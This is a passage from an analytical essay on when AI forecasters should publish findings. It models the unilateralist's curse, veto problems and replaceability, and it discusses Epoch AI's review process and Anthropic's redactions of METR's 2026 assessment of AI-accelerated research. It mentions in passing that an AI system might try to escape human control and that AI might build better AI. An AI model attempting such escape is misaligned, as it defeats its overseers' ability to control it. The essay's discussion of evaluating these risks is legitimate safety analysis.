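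Consultation also becomes less informative. If a team that favours publication learns that the other four oppose it, the odds that the four are right are only about 6 to 1 when the teams share half the variance, rather than 150 to 1. Those odds are still a good reason to hold back, but a team with a specific reason for its confidence might sensibly publish.

A commenter under *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gave the extreme example of a population in which 90% belong to one religion and take their opinion on some question from the same guru. A simple count makes the guru's view look like a broad consensus. The remaining 10% may follow many different teachers and all agree that the guru is wrong, and their agreement could be better evidence than the majority's.

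Shared errors therefore slightly strengthen the case for open publication, because teams need a lower threshold when the curse is weaker. If the five teams' errors were identical but each team still used the threshold of 1.1, they would withhold a finding worth +1 about 55% of the time, compared with 16% under the naive rule. Joint decision-making loses more from shared errors, because its main advantage was accuracy.

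An error that always points the same way is worse. Suppose all five teams overrate publishing by one unit, on top of their independent errors. If a finding has V* = −1, at least one team releases it 97% of the time, and a majority votes for release half the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. A forecasting group that wants useful advice should therefore ask somebody outside its usual circle before revealing its own opinion, so that the adviser doesn't copy it. One forecaster tries to prevent such copying by publishing probabilities close to the ones they would hold if they deferred to nobody.

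### When it matters who publishes

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. This is reasonable in the rabbit example but less so for forecasts, because forecasters choose the title, framing and first readers, and these choices may determine whether a forecast starts a race or a policy debate.

A forum discussion in 2020 was partly about this. OpenAI had recently released GPT-3, a remarkably capable language model for its time. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued that the world might be in an "overhang", meaning that companies could already build something far more powerful and had not noticed. He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital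 investment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Jones expected such projects within months.

One reader offered to share Jones's post on several other sites. Another doubted that it should get much attention, because it was "essentially a persuasive essay" for competing with OpenAI, which this reader considered more altruistic than most AI research groups. Jones replied that technology executives needed little prompting to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked. The sceptic answered that having a thought is much easier than acting on it, and gave the example of carmakers, which could have decided to switch to electric cars at any time in the previous fifteen years but had moved slowly.

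The forum's curator, who chose which posts to promote, had also worried about "infohazard-like risks" but promoted the post after talking to a few more people. Jones asked why. The curator thought that open discussion would help people coordinate, that many researchers already held this view, and that the post had already spread elsewhere and promotion would mostly reach readers who cared about safety. The curator added that the post stressed safety more than most posts of its kind, and expected any post that replaced it to stress safety less.

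This last reason can justify releasing a finding that its holder thinks harmful. Suppose a careful version would do 0.5 units of harm and a careless one would do 1. If four naive teams also hold the finding and the careful team stays silent, there is about a 50% chance that a naive team publishes the careless version. The expected harm is then about 0.5 units whether or not the careful team publishes. With nine naive teams, the chance rises to 79%, so the careful team reduces the expected harm by publishing first.

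The argument works only if the careful version replaces the careless one. If the four other teams might still publish theirs afterwards, raising the total harm back to 1, the expected harm from going first is 0.75 rather than 0.5. Publishing first also makes the harm happen sooner. The argument is also easy to misuse, since few forecasters think their own framing is careless. If all five teams believe they would present the finding most responsibly, they will all hurry to publish before a less careful team does.

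Where framing matters, a joint decision has an advantage that the model leaves out, because the five teams can agree on who should publish and under what title, as well as whether to publish. An unusually favourable estimate may also be less of a warning sign than the model implies, because the team that holds it may be the one best able to publish well.

### Findings come out in pieces

The model treats publication as a single event that releases everything, but forecasters can usually choose what to leave out. In 2023, for example, the group that became METR described its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude but left out the transcripts, the details of the programs it had built around the models, and any detailed discussion of what the models did well or badly.

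Each piece of a forecast has its own V*, so a team gives up less if it holds back only the most sensitive pieces. However, releasing the first piece makes the next one easier to release. Once a trend is public, its explanation looks like a small addition, and people who had never heard of the trend start looking for the explanation.

In the model, several teams publishing the same trend has the same effect as one team publishing it, but readers may dismiss one chart and believe five. At the extreme, each of five teams would add one-fifth of the total effect. With V* = −1 and independent errors, the expected loss would then fall from 0.58 to 0.16, the same as if one team had decided alone. The curse would disappear because the most optimistic team would no longer decide for everybody. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because the first report adds more than a fifth of the effect,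 but repetition makes a claim harder to ignore. A team that stays silent after another has published may therefore still limit the effect.

Other people can also correct published work. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results by fitting several growth curves, including one that speeds up and one that levels off. Forecasts depended heavily on which curve the analyst chose, and the data provided little basis for choosing. The paper also concluded that METR's horizons for 80% reliability were wrong by about a factor of ten. Such checks are possible because METR makes so much of its data public, which is an advantage of openness.

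Corrections don't always reach people before the original claim has influenced them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticized the graph for using unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people, and took its popularity as a sign that flawed research can persuade even experts if it supports what they already believe. If that is right, an overstated trend can influence investors for months before many people pay attention to the criticism.

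### If somebody else would publish it anyway

In the model, a finding stays private for good if none of the teams publishes it. But if a forecast is based on public data, somebody else may be about to release it anyway, in which case a team that publishes it changes only the date it becomes public.

Suppose a finding does good and harm at a steady rate for as long as it is public earlier than it otherwise would have been. A team that publishes today causes 24 months of effects if nobody else would release the finding for two years, but only one month if another team would release it next month. In the second case, V* and the teams' errors in estimating it are both one twenty-fourth as large. The chance of a wrong release is still 58%, but the expected loss for a finding that started at V* = −1 falls from 0.58 to about 0.02. The gain from staying silent shrinks by the same factor.

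Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose organisation housed the group that became METR, argued for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) by appealing to replaceability, the likelihood that others would find the same ideas. One example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it even earlier. Several people had also independently explored programs like AutoGPT. If ideas this useful kept reappearing, withholding one would have delayed its use only briefly.

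Christiano added that some of the lost time would be regained later. Better AI agents would bring powerful AI closer, but they would also use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow it by half a day later. A day of safety research is worth perhaps twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems directly. On these figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. Christiano was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days being regained, which would put the result between a net loss of one day and a net gain of 0.8 days.

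These figures are out of date. Christiano's reasoning relied on companies investing little in agents, and he expected less of the lost time to be recovered later in areas that already attracted heavy spending. By late 2026, agents are one of those areas. He also called his estimate that sharing information about AI's abilities does five to ten times as much good as harm a "wild guess". That estimate mostly concerned measurements of what models can do, and the ratio should be lower for findings about how to improve them.

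The sceptic's point about electric cars and Cameron D.'s essay are both reasons not to assume that every idea is replaceable. A company may know a fact and still need someone to persuade it to act. Like Jones, the independent writer Gwern argued that GPT-3 had been cheap by commercial or government standards and that much larger models were possible. In the discussion under Jones's post, Gwern argued that Google's AI groups could copy OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

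Events partly supported both sides. Nine months after the post, nobody had announced a project close to 100 times the size of GPT-3. Jones called the post "shrill" in hindsight and admitted that persuading people with large budgets was much harder than expected. Two years after the post, Gwern reported that Google's groups had moved "enormously" towards larger models as successful results accumulated. The post seems to have had little effect on either the delay or the change of direction, though we can't know what would have happened without it.

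Replaceability also limits what one team's restraint can achieve. If one of the five teams decides never to publish and the others follow the naive rule, the chance that a finding with V* = −1 is published falls only from 58% to 50%. The eight-point difference is the chance that this team alone would have published. With twenty teams, where the curse is stronger, one team's restraint lowers the chance only from 96.8% to 96.2%.

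Each of the five teams can therefore excuse publishing by saying, truthfully, that its own restraint would hardly matter. If all of them act on that, no team holds the finding back. The excuse fails when the other four teams are going to stay silent, because the fifth then decides whether the finding comes out. If people outside the five teams will calculate it next month, the case for openness is stronger, because even an agreement among all five would achieve little. If only the five teams are likely to find it, the case for deciding jointly is stronger, because a majority vote prevents far more harmful releases than any single team can.

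### Money, attention and different values

A forecast can also make its author rich. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the arrival of superintelligence that was widely read in Silicon Valley. A month later he launched a hedge fund of the same name. Son (2026) reports in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that critics pointed out he had never managed money before. Admirers still searched the fund's quarterly filings for clues about which AI stocks to buy.

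The assets of Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund reached $45 billion in July 2026. Chip stocks then fell, and because the fund had borrowed heavily, it had to sell most of its portfolio at a discount, leaving it with around $10 billion. *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (AsiaOne, 2026) mentioned his nickname, the "Nostradamus of AI". In August, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a new $400 million bet. By November, Aschenbrenner was exploring trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

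None of this proves that he wrote the essay to attract investors, and a fund can collapse from excessive borrowing even if its manager is right about AI. But a forecaster who owns AI stocks gains when readers believe that AI will advance quickly. Most forecasters can expect smaller rewards, such as readers, grants, a better job or a minister's attention. Self-interest can also be a reason not to publish, since an investor with a good forecast may want to buy shares before anyone else sees it.

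In the model, a private reward has the same effect as adding to a team's estimate. Suppose that one of the five teams would gain one unit from publishing and gives this gain as much weight as the common good. For a finding with V* = −1, that team publishes half the time instead of 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five publishes rises from 58% to 75%.

The curse and self-interest need different remedies, however. If every team learned the true V*, the curse would vanish, because well-meaning teams would never publish a harmful finding. A self-interested team would still publish one if its reward outweighed the harm, and teaching it about probability wouldn't change that. Stopping it would take measures that address its incentives, such as required disclosure of its investments, a ban on trading before it publishes, or an editor with nothing to gain from the decision.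 A binding vote would deal with both problems, provided most of the voters don't share the team's financial interest.

Many conflicts of interest are much harder to spot than a hedge fund's. Christiano acknowledged that his arguments might look suspicious because they all favoured sharing information produced by a group he had helped to start. He explained that he had supported the group because he already thought its work was beneficial. That is a good answer, but a biased person could give it just as sincerely.

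Forecasters may also disagree about what counts as good. One might care most about avoiding human extinction, while another gives great weight to the people faster medical progress would save. They could then agree on every consequence of publishing and still disagree about whether to publish. In that case there is no single V* for them to misjudge, and a favourable estimate may reflect different values rather than an error. A vote can still be a fair compromise, but it is no longer evidence about who is right, so a team that loses has less reason to think it was mistaken.

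A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* thought that the curse applies particularly well to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because similar ideas of the common good drew most of its members together. Many AI forecasters have ties to this movement. But members of such a community also read the same things and trust the same people, so the groups most likely to share values are probably also the most likely to share errors. It may be hard to find five real forecasting teams that have the common purpose the model assumes and also make independent mistakes.

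### Which findings fit best

The model fits a finding best if the finding is new, only a few teams could work it out, and it would tell developers what to build. One example is an explanation of which training method caused a sudden jump in ability, known only to three outside groups with access to a company's private results. Developers could use it immediately, and nobody else would be likely to publish it soon. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment may have been of this kind, and the hydrogen bomb's mechanism certainly was when *The Progressive* published it. A single forecaster's caution matters in such cases. If one of three naive teams holds back, the chance that a finding with V* = −1 is published falls from 40% to 29%.

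The finding in the five-team example fits the model less well. It is new, but it comes from public data, so a sixth team could find it at any time. Investors and governments might react to it, but an engineer would not learn what to do from it. Jones's argument about the overhang was similar, because the figures were all available and the possible harm was that the argument would persuade companies to act on them. For findings like these, the decision to publish depends mainly on how soon somebody else would make the same point, and how carefully.

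Routine updates of well-known trends fit the model worst. When METR adds a new model to its time-horizon graph, or Epoch AI updates its index, thousands of people already expect roughly that result, and anyone can extend the line within minutes. One more forecaster commenting on the new point will do little harm and little good. An update can still be a surprise, as METR's was in January 2026, but a forecaster who kept quiet about it could not have kept the numbers secret, because METR had already published them on its website.

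## Whether caution already keeps too much unpublished

The threshold rule corrects a tendency to publish too much, so it would do harm if forecasters already publish too little. The history of dissent can't show whether AI forecasters publish too much or too little, because they work under different pressures than Galileo or Ellsberg did.

### When one objection is enough

Suppose the five teams agree to release their finding only if all of them approve, or one team lets any one of five reviewers stop its release. In this veto case, the least favourable estimate determines the outcome, so even well-meaning and fairly accurate reviewers will block too much.

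If the finding is beneficial, with V* = +1, a reviewer wrongly objects when their error is below −1, which has a 15.9% chance. The chance that at least one of the five objects is

1 − (1 − 0.159)^5 = 57.8%

If five naive teams can each release a finding with V* = −1, at least one will do so about 58% of the time. If five reviewers can each veto it instead, it is released only about once in 10,000 times, because all five have to overrate it.

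*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, describes a spectrum from letting anyone act to requiring everyone to agree. The table shows the whole spectrum for five people with independent errors. The last column again assumes that findings worth +1 and −1 are equally common.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that a harmful finding (V* = −1) comes out | Chance that a beneficial finding (V* = +1) stays private | Average gain per finding |
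|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may publish) | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% | 0.41 |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% | 0.41 |
| 5 (anyone may veto) | 0.01% | 58% | 0.21 |

Bostrom and colleagues treat one person's power to block an action as the same problem in reverse. Under their principle of conformity, people should therefore be slower to block alone, as well as slower to act alone. In one of their examples, a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. Another example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but members often defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements,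 arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

Reviewers can correct for their power to veto a finding, just as teams correct for their power to publish one. Under the assumptions behind the threshold rule, each of five reviewers should object only if they estimate the finding's value at below about −1.1. The five would then block a finding worth +1 about 8% of the time and release one worth −1 about 5% of the time.

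Requiring unanimity makes sense if wrongly publishing a finding is far worse than wrongly withholding it. Compared with a majority vote, giving each of five people a veto stops another 3% of the harmful findings but also another 55% of the beneficial ones. If both kinds are equally common and equally hard to judge, unanimity is worthwhile only if a harmful finding does about 18 times as much harm as a beneficial one does good. Someone who thinks a finding could help cause a catastrophe may accept that ratio, but it is hard to defend for a chart of test scores.

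### How consultation turns into a veto

Advisers can end up with a veto over publishing a forecast even if no one formally gives them one. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022), a founder of effective altruism, described how such vetoes arise in *EA and the current funding situation*, a post about charitable projects. When one person strongly objects to a plan, going ahead feels irresponsible, even when it would be right. Everyone then has a veto over everyone else, so the most pessimistic person decides. MacAskill, crediting Nick Beckstead, called this the "bureaucrat's curse". He thought effective altruists were generally too cautious.

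A commenter replied that the 2016 paper already covers the bureaucrat's curse. It does, and the mathematics is identical. A separate name is still useful, because people tend to cite the unilateralist's curse to stop somebody from acting, and seldom to stop somebody from objecting. In another forum discussion about funding, one participant thought that veto power alone would defeat the curse. It would, but it would create the opposite problem, because any one person could then block an action worth taking.

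Uneven blame also encourages caution. As MacAskill observed, critics attack people for projects that go wrong but almost never for failing to start a project that should have existed. Advisers have a similar incentive to object to publishing a forecast, since nobody will blame them for their warning if it never comes out.

Asking more people can therefore keep more good findings unpublished. Suppose an author drops a finding whenever any adviser strongly objects, that is, puts its value below −1. If the finding is worth +1, each adviser has a 2.3% chance of being that wrong. But an author with five advisers would drop it 11% of the time, and one with twenty would drop it 37% of the time.

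An author who wants wide advice would do better to collect everybody's estimate and follow the middle one, as MacAskill recommends. A lone objection deserves more weight if it rests on a fact that the others didn't know. The author can check this by telling the others the fact and asking for their estimates again.

Advisers can also improve a decision without taking it over, by looking for mistakes in the reasoning. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten organisations that each misjudge a harmful plan 10% of the time, so all ten hold back only 35% of the time. If checking by colleagues and outsiders cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, all ten would hold back 74% of the time. Similarly, if ten reviewers could each veto a beneficial finding, cutting their error rates from 10% to 3% would raise its chance of being published from 35% to 74%.

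MacAskill also thought that the harmful projects people mentioned to him had mostly been grabs for power or the work of people who didn't care what others thought. If forecasting is similar, a norm of asking first will restrain careful people but not careless ones. His post is a poor guide to how well the movement was managing risk, though that doesn't affect the argument about vetoes. He wrote that the community was managing risk "pretty well", and he counted on money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed six months later. A jury eventually convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

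One forum writer applied that argument to censorship. The writer suspected that some people who cited the unilateralist's curse as a reason to suppress posts were protecting a group's power, and called such suppression a "heckler's veto", a term for an offended audience stopping someone from speaking. A board member who blocks a post that all the other members think is fine is acting alone, just like an author who posts something that everyone else thinks is harmful, so the curse is not a reason to give every reviewer a veto.

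The writer suggested that readers' votes might be an adequate check, because a harmful post would quickly become hard to find. Commenters pointed out that votes would come too late for some information, such as a person's home address, and that ordinary readers may miss a danger that experts can see. Both objections apply to forecasts. Another commenter suggested the simpler solution of keeping the reviewers and having them vote.

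The damage from a veto also depends on whether somebody else can still publish. Suppose each of the five teams needs the consent of two reviewers of its own. A finding worth +1 then stays private only 1% of the time, because if one team's reviewers block it, another team will probably get approval and publish it. A finding worth −1 is published 2% of the time. This arrangement works slightly better than a majority vote among the five teams, partly because it uses the judgment of fifteen people.

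If all five teams consult the same two reviewers, though, one mistaken objection stops every team from publishing, and the beneficial finding stays private 29% of the time. This is a realistic worry because many people in the field already defer to the same few people.

### Reasons for longer timelines

Some of the clearest evidence that AI forecasters keep quiet comes from a question a researcher asked on LessWrong. The researcher sometimes had reasons to think that artificial general intelligence might be further away than many people believed, but didn't know whether to discuss those reasons in public. The researcher worried that any account of what AI still lacked would help developers if it was clear enough to convince readers.

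The researcher also saw harm in staying silent. People who wrongly expected AI to arrive soon might suffer severe anxiety or stop saving money. Safety researchers might neglect slower, more fundamental work, and they would lose credibility when their predictions failed. Somebody else would probably make the same arguments before long, but the researcher noticed that this reduces the benefit of publishing them as well as the harm.

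Several respondents recommended withholding at least some information. One proposed telling only a few trusted researchers, guessing that the most influential 5% of people account for more than 70% of the field's impact. Another thought it was enough to say that many obstacles existed without listing them, which would still shift readers' views a little. This would also invite the same suspicion critics had once expressed about secret reasons for short timelines.

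One respondent argued that the public can take in only one simple message, so people should speak as if AI were near unless they had extremely strong evidence that it was not. Others objected that this would look overconfident to the readers who most needed convincing. The respondent later said that the advice was meant for communicating with the general public, and that nobody knew whether AI was near.

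If people who expect AI late withhold their arguments more often than people who expect it soon, the public debate will mislead even careful readers. Suppose 50 forecasters have good arguments for early dates and 50 have equally good arguments for late ones. If 80% of the first group publish but only 40% of the second do, readers will find 40 arguments for early dates and 20 for late ones, and an even split will look like a two-to-one majority. Forecasters who defer to this apparent consensus will make it look even stronger.

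People who expect AI soon also withhold some of their reasons, but they can still show readers a rising trend. People who expect slow progress often find it harder to make their case without saying what is missing.

This difference is easy to exaggerate. Another commenter on LessWrong noted that many arguments for short timelines contain mistakes, which critics can point out without giving developers any ideas. Naam's comparison of projected and actual performance is one such criticism. Other writers have published long arguments against short timelines, and one of them saw essentially no chance, in 2025, of AI arriving within seven years.

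The LessWrong question shows that one forecaster hesitated, and the replies show that some people encouraged silence, but they don't show how common silence is. Rapid progress since then has counted against many arguments for long timelines, so some of those withheld were probably wrong and fairly safe to publish.

### The pressure to publish

Forecasters also have strong reasons to publish. The credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever announces it first, and anyone might notice a trend in public data. If two of the five teams each suspect the other is preparing a chart, both have a reason to hurry, even if neither thinks the chart should come out yet.

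Researchers also advance their careers by publishing in reputable journals or presenting at recognised conferences, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). The Institute warned that stricter norms could push rejected work into places with less scrutiny, but thought this risk was very unlikely to justify keeping the norms loose. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists lost funding and promotion among the penalties for acting alone, but a forecaster who never publishes can also lose both.

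A team that expects AI to transform the world within a year also feels pressure to publish without a long review, because its warning will soon be useless. Forecasters who want readers or donors have another reason to publish, since an unpublished finding can't attract them. These pressures support Bostrom and colleagues' suggestion that scientists may now have little bias against acting alone.

The best evidence on which pressures win comes from experiments on the unilateralist's curse itself, although the discussion of auctions suggested there were none. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Everyone who could cause an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Some experiments were economic games for members of the public, and others presented scenarios to elected policymakers,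 doctors, lawyers and judges, and AI researchers.

Participants usually acted too often. Many went ahead when acting looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act when it seemed worthwhile. This reluctance was usually too weak to cancel the curse, but it reduced excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

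If forecasters behave the same way, they are most likely to publish too readily when many of them have the same finding and none thinks it especially dangerous. Three groups that know how a company achieved a breakthrough would probably come closer to the right amount of caution. But the experiments can't reproduce years of pressure from colleagues, or the rewards of a forecast that makes its author famous, so real forecasters could err further toward publishing or toward withholding.

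### Counting findings that nobody sees

Withheld forecasts are harder to examine than published ones because few people know they exist. The rules for withholding them are mostly private too. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) notes that the AI research organisation Conjecture published its policy on information hazards, and expects that most AI companies have similar policies but keep them private. Unusually, Epoch AI has disclosed a count of the work it has dropped or edited, which the next section describes.

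A complete count of withheld findings would not show whether forecasters publish too much without also knowing how many of the findings should be published. If half the findings are worth +1 and half are worth −1, five naive teams release about 79% of them. Someone with perfect judgment would also release 79% if 79% of the findings were beneficial.

Learning later what somebody withheld may not help much either. Around 2014, one forum writer thought of treating songs as images so that existing methods for changing a picture's style might work on music. The writer didn't post the idea, and the first similar paper they knew of appeared in 2018. The writer could not tell whether posting it would have sped up the research, whether anybody would have acted on it, or whether the idea was any good.

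More useful evidence would come from records that forecasters make when they decide whether to publish. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes such records for safety research. A committee, normally including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, would have to approve each decision to withhold material. It would record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access could reduce it, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider.

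A public log would then record what kind of material the committee had withheld, who had signed the decision and when they would review it, but not the material itself. People could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a delay past the review date. At least half of the members hearing a challenge would have had no part in the original decision.

Navaie's proposal mainly guards against too much secrecy, because the committee has to justify withholding but not publishing. It would miss people who never write their ideas down, such as somebody who privately decides not to explain why AI may be far away. A log entry could itself be an attention hazard. If it revealed that a team had withheld an explanation for a recent jump in ability, competitors would know where to look.

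Auditors could learn more from the log about the direction of error if every reviewer recorded an estimate before hearing anyone else's, because they could then compare the estimates with the decisions. If groups often withheld findings that most reviewers wanted to release, single objections were probably working as vetoes. If findings often came out although most of the people who held them were opposed, the unilateralist's curse was probably the cause. This comparison would not require knowing V*, but it could not detect a mistake that all the reviewers shared. For findings that never reached a reviewer, auditors could survey forecasters anonymously about what they had kept to themselves and whether it pointed to earlier or later dates.

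## What consultation before publication has done in practice

Consulting others before publishing is worthwhile if it keeps harmful findings private or improves what is published, without making readers wait too long or lose too much evidence. Epoch AI's account of its own consultations is a small first test of this.

### Epoch AI's procedure

In 2022, soon after Epoch AI's launch, a staff member explained how the institute decided what to publish. Authors announced plans to release a paper or blog post, and any colleague could object. Under the process described, an objection led to a staff discussion, but nobody had a veto. The staff held the work back if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits, and asked trusted people outside the institute for advice if they could not agree. They shared some of the unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

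When a reader asked how often anyone had objected, the staff member recalled three in-depth discussions about particular pieces of work. None of these discussions led to a substantive change. The staff member also recalled at least three occasions when the institute dropped a project or cut information from an article because it might not want to draw attention to the topic.

The formal discussions changed almost nothing, and all the visible effect came from earlier, informal caution. Authors may have dealt with the objections they expected before announcing anything, or the discussions may have been useless. Three cases are too few to tell, because even if each discussion had an even chance of changing the publication, there would be a one in eight chance that none of them did.

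The count also comes from one person's memory of a very young organisation, and nobody knows whether the unpublished material would have done harm. It does suggest that a small institute can consult its staff and still publish plenty, so consultation probably held back little work, but it can't show that the procedure corrected the unilateralist's curse.

One reader thought it was bad policy to ask organisations about projects they had kept secret, because the organisations might have to lie, but later decided that this was overthinking. The worry helps explain why counts of such projects are rare.

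Epoch AI consulted mainly its own staff, whereas the curse arises between organisations. Internal discussion can still reduce it. Suppose each of the five teams has three members who make independent errors and decide by majority vote. Each team would wrongly release a finding with V* = −1 only 6.8% of the time. The chance of at least one team releasing it would be about 30%, compared with 58% when each team relies on a single estimate. At least one team would still almost always release a finding worth +1.

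If the three colleagues always made the same mistake, though, the chance would go back to 58%. Epoch AI's procedure was weak here because it brought in outsiders only when the staff disagreed, so no outsider would have been asked to check a mistake that the whole staff shared.

No newer count seems to be public, and it is unclear whether Epoch AI still follows the 2022 procedure. Its director later said it would publish some work that might speed up AI, which suggests that an objector now needs a stronger case. Epoch AI's openness also let Anthropic build an internal version of its index of AI ability. METR then used that version to measure how much Anthropic had sped up, a use nobody could have planned in 2022.

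### What Anthropic removed from METR's work

On 5 November 2026, METR released two documents about AI's role in Anthropic's research. One was the assessment that set off the rush of new forecasts. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined part of a report Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

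METR prepared both documents during the same visit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says a small team spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. For the review, Anthropic also shared a private version of its August report.

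Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR decided what to conclude. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended significantly on it.

The review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The assessment lost more to redactions, which METR said removed "a majority" of its most informative evidence. That could mean slightly more than half or nearly all of it. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

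The public was left mainly with the index. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted version, noted that Anthropic had removed the reasons for this. The analysis of possible bottlenecks went too, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

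Anthropic has rivals and was protecting its own confidential information, so this case differs from five forecasters consulting a sixth. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it kept some safety evidence private because the evidence could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

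A forecaster who cared only about the common good might have removed the same details for the same reason. The two motives would lead to different choices about a detail that would embarrass Anthropic without helping a competitor, and one such detail became public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

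Anthropic let METR publish that criticism. This is some evidence that the company was not using its powers to protect its reputation, though outsiders can't tell what else it removed.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published on 20 October. It removed nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes. In November, with no stated right to veto publication, it removed most of the best evidence from a later METR review. This is probably because an evaluator with more access will usually have more information that the company wants to keep private. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, whereas the later team had 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff.

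Consultation sometimes improved the documents. For a pilot review in 2025, METR read drafts of Anthropic's report and asked for more evidence, and both sides revised their texts several times. In May 2026, METR released an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report. The update anticipated changes to that report, and METR expected Anthropic to make them in the public version (METR, 2026). These exchanges concerned whether the claims were right and well supported, not whether they should be published.

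The November consultation probably delayed publication very little, because METR published a week after its access ended. Its larger effect was to keep evidence from readers, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". In September, Cotra had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, partly because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to learn how to weigh it.

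Still, Anthropic would hardly have opened its records without some right to redact, so the realistic alternative was no report. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them for that reason, and suggested that Congress get the full version.

### A forecast five days later

Lifland and colleagues published their new timelines on 10 November. They said they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions, and asked readers to correct any mistakes.

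The group made this large revision in a hurry. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group now inferred a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's findings. They expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They had not yet worked out why their earlier model had been wrong.

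Mowshowitz thought that such revisions went in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration all along.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had also reacted quickly, made a more detailed criticism. Tadepalli had spent eight hours writing a review of METR's assessment and had largely endorsed it, but by 22 November was much less comfortable with that position and thought that people were "updating too quickly" (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli, 2026).

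One objection was that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation for the speed-up, but not faster growth in the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. According to one model of AI research, if the latter had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI. A company has good reason to buy more computing power for testing when AI makes its researchers more productive, because they then have more ideas to test. A follow-up on 28 November, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), put AI's own share of the acceleration below one half.

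If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, counted multiplicatively, then AI has multiplied progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If AI accounts for half of the change, it has multiplied progress by about 1.4.

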